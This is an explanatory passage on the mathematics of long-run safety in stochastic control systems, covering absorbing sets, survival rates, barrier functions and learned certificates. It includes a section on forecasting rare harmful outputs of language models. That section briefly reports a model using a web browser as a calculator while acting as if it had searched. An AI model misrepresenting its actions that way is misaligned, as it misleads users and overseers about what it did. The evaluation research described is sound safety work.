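Tkachev and Abate use the system x' = σxw, with σ below 1.89, to show that the other conditions matter as well. If 0 is removed from the safe set [−1, 1], the remaining set is still bounded but no longer includes all of its boundary. It also contains no absorbing set, since a large enough draw of w can carry the system out of the set from any state other than 0. The system still has a positive probability of staying safe forever from those states. Runs that stay safe converge towards 0 but, with probability one, never reach it.

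The continuity condition fails if 0 stays in the safe set but the dynamics change so that a system at exactly 0 jumps to the unsafe state 2. The safe set is compact again and has no absorbing subset. Runs that start elsewhere almost never hit 0 exactly, so the jump doesn't affect them, and many stay safe forever.

Both exceptions are rather artificial. Engineers usually work with closed safe sets, and dynamics with jumps are common mainly where a controller switches between modes. Unbounded safe sets are more common, for example when only a minimum altitude or bank balance matters.

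### Systems with a controller

When the system has a controller, the question is whether any policy can keep it safe. A set is weakly absorbing if, in each of its states, at least one action keeps the system in the set with probability one. With a compact safe set, finitely many actions and continuous dynamics, some policy has a positive probability of keeping the system safe forever from some state if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty weakly absorbing set. The proof is nearly the same as before, but V is now the highest probability of staying safe forever that any policy achieves. At a state that maximises V, the best action must lead with probability one to states that also maximise V.

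When no such set exists, the controller can only delay failure. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes*, compute the best chance of surviving n steps by a recursion. It starts with the value 1 at every safe state and 0 at every unsafe state. Each round replaces the value at each safe state with the largest expected next-state value that any action gives. If every safe state has a value of at most some β < 1 after m rounds, then for any k, no policy survives mk steps with probability above βᵏ, even if it randomises or uses the whole history.

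In the system x' = x + u + w, the noise w is uniform on [−2, 2], the safe set is [−4, 4], and the push u has limited strength. If u can reach 2 in either direction, the controller can cancel the worst disturbance at the edge, so [−4, 4] is weakly absorbing. (Here u takes a continuous range of values, but the theorem extends to closed and bounded ranges.) If u can reach only 1.9, the controller can guarantee surviving one step only from states in [−3.9, 3.9]. Each further round removes another 0.1 from both ends, and nothing is left after 22 rounds, so failure is certain under every policy.

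With infinitely many possible actions, a system can look safe over every finite horizon and still be certain to fail. Tkachev and colleagues give an example in which the controller first picks a whole number and the state then counts down from it by one each step until it reaches a forbidden state. For any n, the controller can pick a number larger than n, so the best chance of surviving n steps is 1. But every choice eventually leads to failure, so the best chance of surviving forever is 0.

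### Finding the safe states in a finite decision process

If a decision process has finitely many states and actions, a short algorithm finds every state from which a policy can avoid failure with certainty:

1. Start with W equal to the safe set.
2. In each state of W, delete every action that has a positive probability of leading outside W.
3. Remove from W every state that has no actions left.
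4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Take a robot that can be at its dock, in a hall, on a ramp or at an edge, and that fails if it falls:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Wait | Dock |
| Dock | Drive out | Hall |
| Hall | Return | Dock |
| Hall | Go forward | Hall 50%, ramp 50% |
| Ramp | Reverse | Hall 95%, edge 5% |
| Ramp | Go forward | Edge |
| Edge | Reverse | Ramp 90%, fall 10% |

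In the first round, the edge loses its only action because the robot can fall, so the edge leaves W. In the second round, both actions on the ramp can lead to the edge, so the ramp leaves W too. In the third round, the hall loses the action "go forward" but keeps "return". Nothing changes after that, and the algorithm ends with the dock and the hall in W.

Each round before the last removes at least one state, so the algorithm always stops. A state removed from W in round k has a positive chance of failure within k steps under every policy, so the algorithm never removes a state wrongly. In every state that remains, any remaining action keeps the robot in W. The final W is therefore the largest weakly absorbing subset of the safe set. The robot can choose freely among the remaining actions, for example to collect the most reward. The algorithm depends only on which transitions are possible,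 not on their exact probabilities.

Requiring certainty can exclude states that are very safe. Suppose the robot always reverses, and let r and e be its chances of never falling when it starts on the ramp and at the edge. Then r = 0.95 + 0.05e and e = 0.9r, which gives about 99.5% from the ramp and 89.5% from the edge. Both papers by Tkachev and Abate show that such equations have a unique solution in a finite Markov chain if the largest absorbing set is found first and V is set to 1 on it. Without that step, the equations can have infinitely many solutions. One of them is zero everywhere, whether or not the system is safe.

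### Why continuous systems are harder

In a continuous space, the corresponding procedure computes the sequence A₀, A₁, A₂, … and may never end. Even for the noise-free system x' = 2x with safe set [−1, 1], each round halves the interval, which shrinks to the absorbing set {0} only in the limit. Tkachev and Abate knew of no general automatic method for computing absorbing sets exactly. They also point out that no other approach can avoid this difficulty, because deciding whether V is zero everywhere amounts to deciding whether an absorbing set exists.

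An approximate calculation can prove that no absorbing set exists, but not that one does. Suppose that in each round a program keeps a state if its next state remains in the current set with probability at least 1 − δ, instead of exactly 1. The sets it finds are then at least as large as the true ones, so if they become empty, there is no absorbing set. In the Gaussian example, δ = 0.00001 empties the set in the first round. With δ = 0.03, the program keeps all of [−4, 4] forever because the per-step risk never exceeds 0.023, so the set looks absorbing even though failure is certain.

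Searching for robust invariant sets can also give a partial answer. Wu and colleagues look for a polynomial whose positive region is robust invariant. In a predator–prey model, their first search found a region covering about 66% of the safe disc, and a later calculation found one covering about 80%. Any region found this way is guaranteed to be robust invariant, but a failed search does not show that none exists.

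Another common approach divides the state space into small cells and analyses the resulting finite chain. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard bound on the error in the computed probability. The bound is the product of the number of steps, the cell size, the volume of the state space and a constant that measures how fast the transition density changes with the state. For the Gaussian example on [−4, 4], this is about 0.97 times the number of steps times the cell width. With cells 0.001 wide, the error bound is about 10% after 100 steps and about 97% after 1,000, which makes it almost useless. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% over 1,000 steps would take about 775,000 cells, even though the problem has only one dimension. Because the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, no cell width makes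 it useful for an infinite horizon.

A sharper analysis can't remove this problem in general, because a tiny error at each step can completely change the infinite-horizon answer. Tkachev and Abate alter a system with an absorbing set so that, with a small probability δ at each step, the next state comes from a fixed distribution that includes unsafe states. The one-step probabilities change very little, but V falls from 1 to 0 on the absorbing set, however small δ is. They conclude that if a model comes only from interpolating measurements, a negligible change to it can always remove its absorbing sets. Errors can also make an unsafe system look safe. Under the policy u = −x, the running example with Gaussian noise has a per-step risk of 0.000063 at every state. A program that rounds probabilities to three decimals rounds this to 0 and reports that the system is safe forever.

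V can be computed accurately if the absorbing set is known from the structure of the system. Tkachev and Abate remove a small neighbourhood of the absorbing set from the safe set and treat it as a target. The remaining set has no absorbing subset, so the chance that the system is still in it falls to zero geometrically, and the problem can be approximated over a finite horizon. They tested this on a two-dimensional nonlinear system with noise that vanishes at the origin. The total error in V was at most 0.232: up to 0.02 from the neighbourhood, 0.112 from stopping after 50 steps and 0.1 from the grid. The calculation took 24 hours on an Intel Core i5 processor.

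## How long until failure

Even if a system is certain to fail, this matters little in practice if the failure will probably come long after the system's working life has ended. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) makes this point about robots walking on rough ground. A robot that is sure to fall eventually is not stable, but calling it unstable is misleading if it usually walks for days first. The paper calls such robots "metastable", a term from physics that also describes diamonds and the slowly fading recording on a magnetic tape. The useful measure for these systems is the time to failure, which can be calculated from a single matrix for a finite Markov chain.

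### The survival rate of a finite chain

Suppose a walking robot is steady, wobbling or fallen, and cannot get up after a fall:

| Now | Steady next | Wobbling next | Fallen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Wobbling | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities between the safe states, with rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.60, 0.24). If the row vector μ lists the starting probabilities, the entries of μQⁿ are the probabilities of being steady and of wobbling at step n without having fallen, and their sum is P(T > n).

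The powers of a matrix depend on its eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which vQ = λv has a nonzero solution v. Here they are 0.99 and 0.20, and the chance of surviving n steps is

- (80 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.20ⁿ)/79 for a robot that starts steady,
- (64 × 0.99ⁿ + 15 × 0.20ⁿ)/79 for one that starts wobbling.

The terms with 0.20ⁿ become negligible within a few steps. After that, the chance of survival shrinks by 1% per step from either start, so the survival rate is 0.99. A wobbly start multiplies the chance of survival by a fixed factor of 0.8 but does not change the rate.

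The left eigenvector for 0.99, scaled to sum to 1, is (15/16, 1/16). This is the quasi-stationary distribution, the long-run distribution of states among robots that have not fallen. If 1,600 robots follow this distribution, 1,500 are steady and 100 are wobbling. At the next step, 16 of the wobbling robots fall on average, which leaves 1,485 steady and 99 wobbling. The group is 1% smaller, but the ratio is still 15 to 1.

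A robot whose starting state is drawn from this distribution therefore has a 1% risk of failure at every step, given survival so far, and its mean time to failure is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps. The mean from a particular state equals 1 plus the sum of the means at the safe states that can follow, each weighted by its transition probability. Solving the two resulting linear equations gives 101.25 steps from steady and 81.25 from wobbling.

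The same method works for any finite chain in which every safe state can reach every other without a failure and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. Q then has one positive eigenvalue larger in absolute value than all the others, and its eigenvector has only positive entries. If the safe states split into groups that the system can leave but not return to, the long-run rate can depend on where the system starts.

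A system can fail well before its mean time to failure. In the example, 9.6% of robots started from the quasi-stationary distribution fall within the first 10 steps, and 37% last more than 100. When a mission is much shorter than the mean time to failure, the chance of failure is roughly the mission length divided by that mean. Keeping the chance to at most 1% therefore requires a mean time to failure about 100 times the mission length.

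Continuous systems have a survival rate too. For the Gaussian version of the running example, it is about 0.99949, which gives a mean time to failure of about 1,950 steps. Half of the runs fail within about 1,350 steps, which lies between the earlier bounds of 940 and 11,000.

### Why slightly less noise can buy a much longer life

Let the noise have an adjustable strength σ, so that x' = 0.5x + σw. To leave [−4, 4], the state needs a run of outward pushes that overcomes the halving at each step. The probability density of a sequence of pushes z₁, …, z_N is proportional to

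e^(−(z₁² + … + z_N²)/(2σ²)).

When σ is small, the sequence of pushes with the smallest sum of squares is far more likely than any other that leads out. A single push from 0 to 4 has a sum of 16. A gradual climb through the states 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 reduces the sum to 12. Its last three pushes are 0.75, 1.5 and 3, preceded by ever smaller ones. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no sequence has a smaller sum. The probability of an exit at any given time is therefore of the order of e^(−6/σ²), and the mean wait grows like e^(6/σ²).

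For x' = ax + σw with |a| < 1, a start at 0 and safe set [−L, L], the general formula is

ln(mean time to failure) ≈ (1 − a²)L²/(2σ²).

Jung (2012) proves in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes* that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as σ goes to 0, and extends the result to several dimensions. The right-hand side is L² divided by twice the long-run variance the state would have if it kept going after exits. Physicists have known laws of this kind since Hendrik Kramers's 1940 work on particles escaping over an energy barrier. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell later built a general theory of systems with small noise.

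| Noise strength σ | e^(6/σ²) | Mean time to failure, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1,950 |
| 0.9 | 1,650 | 8,600 |
| 0.8 | 11,800 | 68,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |

The exponential captures how the mean life grows as the noise shrinks, but the exact mean life here is five to nine times larger. At one step per second, halving the noise extends the mean life from 33 minutes to about 7,400 years.

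Better control also raises the exponent. The policy u = −x cancels the whole deviation at each step, so a = 0 and the 6 becomes 8. At σ = 1 the mean time is then about 15,800 steps. *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes* (Högnäs and Jung, 2019) applies the argument about the most likely exit path to nonlinear systems, originally to study how long a population lasts before extinction. For x' = 0.8x + σw on [−1, 1], the logarithm of the mean time grows like 0.18/σ² as σ shrinks. If the system also resets deviations below 0.2 to zero and pulls larger ones in by a further 0.16, the paper's upper bound on this growth is about 0.40/σ².

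However, the gain from reducing the noise depends on the noise's tails. Large pushes are extremely rare under Gaussian noise. If the chance of a push larger than z falls only as 1/z³, a single large push usually causes failure, and halving the noise multiplies the mean time to failure by only about eight.

### Robots that are sure to fall

Byl and Tedrake's simplest walker is a rimless wheel with eight spokes that rolls down a slope, landing on one spoke after another. The slope varies randomly at each step, with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The wheel fails when it is too slow to roll over the next spoke. Byl and Tedrake divided its speed into 250 values, added a failed state and computed the eigenvalues of the transition matrix. The survival rate was 0.999998446 per step, so the mean time to failure was about 643,600 steps.

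The next eigenvalue was about 0.5, so the influence of the starting speed roughly halved at every step, and the mean time to failure was almost the same for every starting speed. Most failures came from sudden transitions out of ordinary speeds, not dangerously slow ones, so a warning system that detects only slow wheels would miss many of them.

Byl and Tedrake also simulated a passive two-legged walker on a 4-degree slope. When the slope varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the walker took about 180,000 steps on average before falling. A version with a different distribution of mass averaged only about 20 steps on equally rough ground. Doubling the standard deviation to 1 degree cut the first walker's average to either 390 or about 20 steps; the paper gives both figures.

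The largest gains came from control and information about the terrain. Byl and Tedrake gave a similar walker a motor at the hip and a push-off at each step, and used dynamic programming to choose the angle between its legs. The ground was level on average, but each step went up or down by a random height with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The walker averaged 76 steps before failing when its controller used only these statistics, and 12,000 when the controller also used the height of the next step. With a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the averages were about 10,000 steps and more than a billion.

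These results are for simulated walkers, and the controllers do not exactly maximise the mean time to failure, because the algorithm gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before to keep the sums finite. Even so, the comparison shows that knowing a walker is certain to fall eventually is little help in judging its design, since this is true of both the walker that lasts 76 steps and the one that lasts a billion.

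### Learning to maximise the survival rate

Computing the survival rate requires the transition probabilities. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns to maximise this rate from observed transitions alone. Each decision consists of a regular action, which serves the task, and an emergency action, which keeps the system safe. The algorithm chooses the emergency action that gives the highest survival rate against the worst possible regular action, so that safety does not depend on how the task controller behaves.

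The method builds on power iteration, which finds the leading eigenvalue by repeated multiplication. For the wobbling robot, multiplying Q by the column (1, 1) gives (1, 0.84), the chances of surviving one step from each state. After two more multiplications, the second entry is about 0.80 times the first, and each further multiplication multiplies both entries by about 0.99. This factor is the survival rate, and the ratio of the entries compares the two states' chances of long-term survival.

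Lin and colleagues replace the multiplication with samples. Their table has an entry for every combination of state, regular action and emergency action. After each transition, the algorithm moves the relevant entry towards 0 if the next state is unsafe. Otherwise it moves the entry towards the next state's value under the best emergency action and the worst regular one, divided by the value of a fixed reference entry. The division stops the entries from shrinking to zero, and the reference entry's value converges to the best survival rate.

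A second, slower learning process picks regular actions that minimise the task's average cost. It uses transition probabilities conditioned on survival into the distant future. In the robot example, this conditioning raises the chance that a wobbling robot becomes steady from 0.60 to about 0.76. The process therefore minimises the average cost among runs that don't fail.

The convergence proof assumes that the safe states form an irreducible chain under every policy, meaning the system can get from any safe state to any other without failing. This excludes policies that keep the system in one part of the safe set, such as one that keeps a robot at its dock forever, even though such policies are often the only way to stay safe forever. Under the assumption, a policy can keep the system safe forever only if no safe state carries any risk of failure.

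The eigenvalue is less informative without the assumption. If a robot never leaves its dock once there, the leading eigenvalue is 1 even if the robot starts on a ramp and almost always falls before reaching the dock. The eigenvalue describes the safest group of states, so the designer also has to check the chance of reaching those states.

Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on two tasks. In GridWorld, an agent whose movement randomly slips must cross a five-by-five grid with three hazardous cells between the start and the goal. CarGoal simplifies a driving task from the Safety Gymnasium simulator and has 169 safe states and a barrier of hazards that the car has to drive around. In both tasks, the emergency controller chooses between a normal mode and a shield that makes entering a hazard impossible.

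They trained each method with 100 random seeds and evaluated the final policies over at most 60 decisions. Their algorithm had a violation probability of zero. Two earlier methods, RCRL and RESPO, had the same actions available but violated the constraint often and reached the goal less often. Their algorithm had therefore learned to use the shield, while the other two had not. But with the shield, the best survival rate is 1, so neither task tests how well the algorithm postpones failures that no policy can avoid. The theorem also does not cover CarGoal, because its safe states are not irreducible.

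### Rare failures over many queries

For a language model that answers millions of people, the natural unit of time is a query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query x a probability p(x) that a random answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. If the model answers n queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) ⋯ (1 − p(xₙ)).

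The survival product also applies here, with queries in place of steps. If the queries are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of surviving each query is 1 minus the average of p, and the mean number of queries up to and including the first failure is 1 divided by that average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of failure. That means one failure a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on any day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same point for a billion users and a one-in-a-billion failure.

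A small test can miss rare failures. Suppose one query in 100,000 has a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer and the rest have none. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including no dangerous query. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99%.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate the tail of p from a small number of queries to a large one. They estimate p for each test query, keep the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit that line and extend it to find how high p should get among, say, 100,000 queries.

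They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries, forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a likely failure, but too rough to certify that the chance is below a limit such as 1%.

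The extrapolation needs accurate values of p, which asking each query once does not provide. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they took only the model's most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples. One version alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0002, the estimate is 0.0001. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

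The estimate can also have a huge variance or collapse if the altered model rarely produces one kind of harmful answer that the original model does give, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second model by sampling only from the original and repeatedly shifting effort towards partial answers that look likely to end in a failure.

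### Changing conditions and too few failures

A survival rate describes a system whose rules stay the same. If the noise in the running example has strength 0.5 for 99% of the time and strength 1 for the rest, in long spells, the mean time to failure drops from 2.3 × 10¹¹ steps to about 195,000, and almost every failure happens in a spell of stronger noise. An engineer who measured the noise only in ordinary conditions would overestimate the system's life by a factor of about a million.

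Language models are just as sensitive to changes in their inputs. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so their forecasts do not cover users who adapt their wording to what works.

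In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use at OpenAI. They took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half.

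The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues trace this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which contributed more to the error than the change in what users asked. Without those differences, their largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

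Even under constant conditions, rare failures provide little data. If n independent trials produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. A million trials without a failure therefore support a mean time to failure of at least about 330,000 trials. With ten failures in 10,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018, almost a factor of four. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, the size that Williams and colleagues use to illustrate the limits of their method.

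Engineers can produce more failures by testing under harsher conditions, then extrapolate to normal ones, but the extrapolation magnifies small errors. In the running example, the mean times to failure at σ = 1 and σ = 0.9 are 1,950 and 8,600 steps. Extrapolating the logarithm of the mean time linearly in 1/σ² gives 3.4 × 10¹¹ steps at σ = 0.5, close to the true 2.3 × 10¹¹. If the mean time at σ = 0.9 is overestimated by 20%, the prediction becomes ten times larger.

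## Barrier functions that bound the risk of a whole trajectory

When failures are too rare to measure, a designer has to prove that a system is safe enough. The easiest proof would check one step at a time. A one-step rule that limits the expected value of a suitable function of the state bounds the risk of a whole trajectory. It is not enough to require that the next state is safe with high probability, because the small risks add up.

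Let B be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Such a barrier function works like a danger score. Suppose that from every safe state x, the expected score after one step is at most the present score:

E[B(x')] ≤ B(x).

Then the chance of ever failing is at most B(x₀), the score at the start. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, though control engineers often name it after Joseph Doob. *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) traces its use in barrier functions to work on continuous-time systems by Stephen Prajna and co-workers in the 2000s.

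To prove the inequality, let Yₜ be the score at step t if the system has not yet failed, and the score at the moment of failure otherwise. The expected score cannot rise before a failure, and Yₜ stays constant after one. So Yₜ is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value, and E[Yₙ] ≤ B(x₀) for every n. If the system has failed by step n, Yₙ is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. The chance of failure by step n is therefore at most E[Yₙ], which is at most B(x₀). Since this bound holds for every n, it also holds for the chance of ever failing.

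Without freezing, the same calculation would bound only the chance of being unsafe at step n and would leave out earlier failures from which the system had recovered. Freezing also lets B meet the condition only at safe states. Wu, Yu and colleagues use freezing to drop the assumption in earlier work that the system can never leave the region under study.

### Choosing the score

For the gambler who wins each round with probability 0.6, let B = (2/3)ᵏ when the fortune is k units, so B is 1 at ruin. The expected value of B after one round is 0.6 × (2/3)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹, which equals (2/3)ᵏ. Ville's inequality therefore bounds the chance of ruin from 10 units by (2/3)¹⁰, the exact value calculated earlier.

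Usually the bound is looser and depends heavily on the choice of B. For the system with fading noise, x' = 0.5x + 0.5xw, with safe set [−4, 4] and x₀ = 1, the score x²/16 gives a bound of 6.25%, as before. The score (x/4)⁴ lowers the bound to 0.39%, and |x/4|⁵ lowers it to 0.10%. The sixth power is not valid because its expected value grows by 19% per step.

The best possible score for a state is the probability of ever failing from that state. This score is 1 on the unsafe set, and at each safe state it equals its expected value at the next step. Ville's inequality can therefore, in principle, give the exact failure probability. But a designer who knew this score would not need a bound, so the practical task is to find a simple score that lies above it.

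A poor bound can result from either the system or the choice of barrier, so Wu, Yu and colleagues also compute upper bounds on the chance of staying safe forever. One such bound uses two bounded functions, v and w. The function v is at most 1 on the unsafe set, and at every safe state its expected next value is at least its present value. From each safe state x, w rises by at least v(x) on average in one step. The chance of ever failing is then at least v(x₀), so the chance of staying safe forever is at most 1 − v(x₀). This holds because w is bounded and can't keep rising forever, so the average of v over the runs that never fail cannot stay above any positive constant.

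### When the expected score rises

In the Gaussian version of the running example, every run eventually fails. Any B that satisfies Ville's condition must therefore be at least 1 at every starting state, which makes it useless. A weaker condition still gives a bound over a finite horizon. If the expected score rises by at most c per step from every safe state, the same proof gives

P(T ≤ H) ≤ B(x₀) + cH.

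Control theorists call the score of such a system a c-martingale, and the method goes back to a 1967 book by Harold Kushner. For any positive c, the bound exceeds 100% after enough steps, so it gives no information about risk over an infinite horizon.

For x' = 0.5x + w with x₀ = 0 and B = x²/16, the mean of x'² is 0.25x² + 1, so B changes on average by (1 − 0.75x²)/16 per step. This change is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1/16, so the bound on the probability of failure within H steps is H/16. The bound reaches 100% after 16 steps, although fewer than 1% of runs have failed by then.

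An exponential score does better. Let B = e^(0.3(x² − 16)), which is 1 at the edges of the safe set and only 0.0082 at its centre. Integrating against the normal density gives

E[B(x')] = e^(0.1875x² − 4.8)/√0.4.

The rise is again largest at x = 0, where it is about 0.0048. The bound stays below 100% for 207 steps, and tuning the constant 0.3 extends this to only about 235 steps.

| Score B | c | Bound, 10 steps | Bound, 100 steps | Bound, 1,000 steps |
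|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²/16 | 0.0625 | 63% | over 100% | over 100% |
| 1 if unsafe, 0 if safe | 0.023 | 23% | over 100% | over 100% |
| e^(0.3(x² − 16)) | 0.0048 | 5.6% | 49% | over 100% |
| 1 − m(x)/m(0) | 0.00051 | 0.5% | 5.1% | 51% |
| True chance of failure | | 0.4% | 5.0% | 40% |

The score in the second row jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the safe set. Its largest expected rise is the largest per-step risk, so the method reduces to adding up a constant risk at every step. Laurenti and Lahijanian show how much a smoother score can help in the system x' = x + w, where the noise w has standard deviation 0.1, the safe set is [−1, 1] and the start lies within 0.25 of the centre. Over ten steps, the score that jumps gives a lower bound of 0 on the probability of staying safe, because a system at the edge leaves at the next step with probability one half. A polynomial score of degree four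 gives a lower bound of 83%, and the true probability is about 99%.

In the fourth row of the table, m(x) is the mean number of steps until failure from x, with m = 0 on the unsafe set. From every safe state, m falls by one per step on average, so the score rises by exactly 1/m(0), or about 1/1,950, on average. Following the frozen process until failure gives 1 ≤ B(x₀) + c × m(x₀) for every valid B, so the bound always reaches 100% by the mean time to failure, and no other score can keep it below 100% for longer than this one does.

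Even this score bounds the risk over 1,000 steps at 51%, when the true risk is 40%, because the bound adds c at every step, including for runs that have already failed. Laurenti and Lahijanian derive the bound from the exact backward recursion for the chance of failure within H steps. They first replace the unsafe set's indicator function with B, then replace the change at each step with its worst case. They show that bounds from such barriers need not converge to the true probability, whereas dividing the state space into ever smaller cells gives bounds that do, but takes more computation.

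### Learning a controller together with its certificate

If the controller is a neural network, finding a barrier by hand is rarely practical. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train the controller and the barrier together. They want the system to reach a target set, without entering the unsafe set first, with probability at least p. Their certificate is a continuous function V that they call a reach-avoid supermartingale. It has to meet four conditions:

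1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, the expected next value of V is at least ε below its present value at every state outside the target where V ≤ 1/(1 − p).

Multiplying V by 1 − p gives a barrier function whose initial value is at most 1 − p. By Ville's inequality, the system enters the unsafe set before the target with probability at most 1 − p. The fixed decrease also keeps a run from going on forever without reaching either the target or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). V starts at 1 or less, falls by at least ε per step on average until then, and can't go below 0, so the run reaches one of the two within 1/ε steps on average.

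The Gaussian example has such a certificate, although every run eventually fails. Let the system start at x = 2, with target [−1.5, 1.5], and let V = 10e^(0.2(x² − 16)). V is 0.91 at the start and at least 10 on the unsafe set, and its expected value falls at every state between the target and the unsafe set. So at least 90% of runs reach the target before they leave [−4, 4]. The certificate doesn't bound the risk after that, so it gives lasting safety only if the system never leaves the target.

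Žikelić and colleagues find V by running two programs, a learner and a verifier, in a loop. They first train the controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for unsafe states. The learner then trains a second neural network as V while continuing to adjust the controller. Its loss function penalises violations of the conditions at a list of sample states. At each state, the learner estimates the expected next value of V by averaging over random noise draws.

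The verifier has to establish the conditions at infinitely many states, so it places a grid over the state space with every state within a small distance τ of a grid point. It also computes a bound K on how fast the expected decrease in V can change between states, based on the steepness of the dynamics, the controller and V. If V is expected to fall by more than τK at a grid point, it is also expected to fall at every state within distance τ. To bound the expected value of V at the next state, the verifier divides the noise range into intervals and uses the largest value of V on each.

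When the verifier finds a violation, it adds the state where the violation occurs to the learner's list, and training continues with a finer grid. The loop ends with a proof or a timeout. Random sampling in the learner does not weaken the proof, because the verifier checks the final network independently of how the learner trained it.

Žikelić and colleagues tried the method on a two-dimensional linear system with limited control, a noisy inverted pendulum and a task in which an agent has to get past two obstacles. They allowed three hours per run. The table gives the highest probability that they could certify:

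| Task | New method | Earlier certificate | Repair of a weak controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | none |
| Obstacle avoidance | 90.4% | none | 80.9% |

The earlier certificate proves only that the system reaches the target, and Žikelić and colleagues derived a safety bound from it afterwards. The comparison shows the value of training for reaching the target and safety together. In the last column, they started from controllers with a fifth of the usual preliminary training. Verification failed on all three tasks when these controllers were held fixed, but succeeded on two when the loop could adjust them.

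The repaired controller for the linear system has a higher certified probability than the one that started with more training. But a certified probability is only a lower bound, and it depends on both how safe the controller is and how well the search for V went. Comparing certified probabilities is therefore a poor way to rank controllers by their true safety.

### A tighter bound, and tasks in several parts

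In a 2023 follow-up, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, get more out of the same kind of certificate. Let λ be the lowest value of V on the unsafe set, so that the original bound on the chance of failure is 1/λ. Suppose that outside the target the expected next value is at most γV for some γ < 1, and that V can change by at most s in one step. V then needs at least (λ − 1)/s steps to climb from 1 to λ. Let N be this number, rounded down. The new bound is

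P(failure before the target) ≤ γᴺ/λ.

The proof applies Ville's inequality to V(xₜ)/γᵗ, which is still a supermartingale. Failure cannot happen before step N, so this ratio is at least λ/γᴺ whenever a failure occurs. With γ = 0.99, s = 0.5 and λ = 100, the bound on the probability of failure drops from 1% to about 0.14%.

Žikelić and colleagues describe the improvement as exponential in λ, which is true if γ stays fixed as λ grows. But their conversion from the original condition, with its fixed decrease ε, gives γ = 1 − ε/λ, which approaches 1. Since ε cannot exceed s, that conversion gains at most about a factor of three. A larger gain requires V to fall in proportion to its size. The bound also requires a limit on how far the system can move in one step, which Gaussian noise violates.

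They needed the tighter bound for tasks with several parts, where the risks of the parts accumulate. In their test, an agent moves with random noise through a square of nine rooms and must not touch the walls. They could not certify any probability of success for a single controller that goes from the bottom-left room to the top-right one. They then trained separate controllers for shorter trips between rooms. The best certified route has three legs, with probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33% for the whole route. None of the trajectories they plotted for these controllers hit a wall, so the true probability is probably much higher.

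### Certifying safety from samples of the noise

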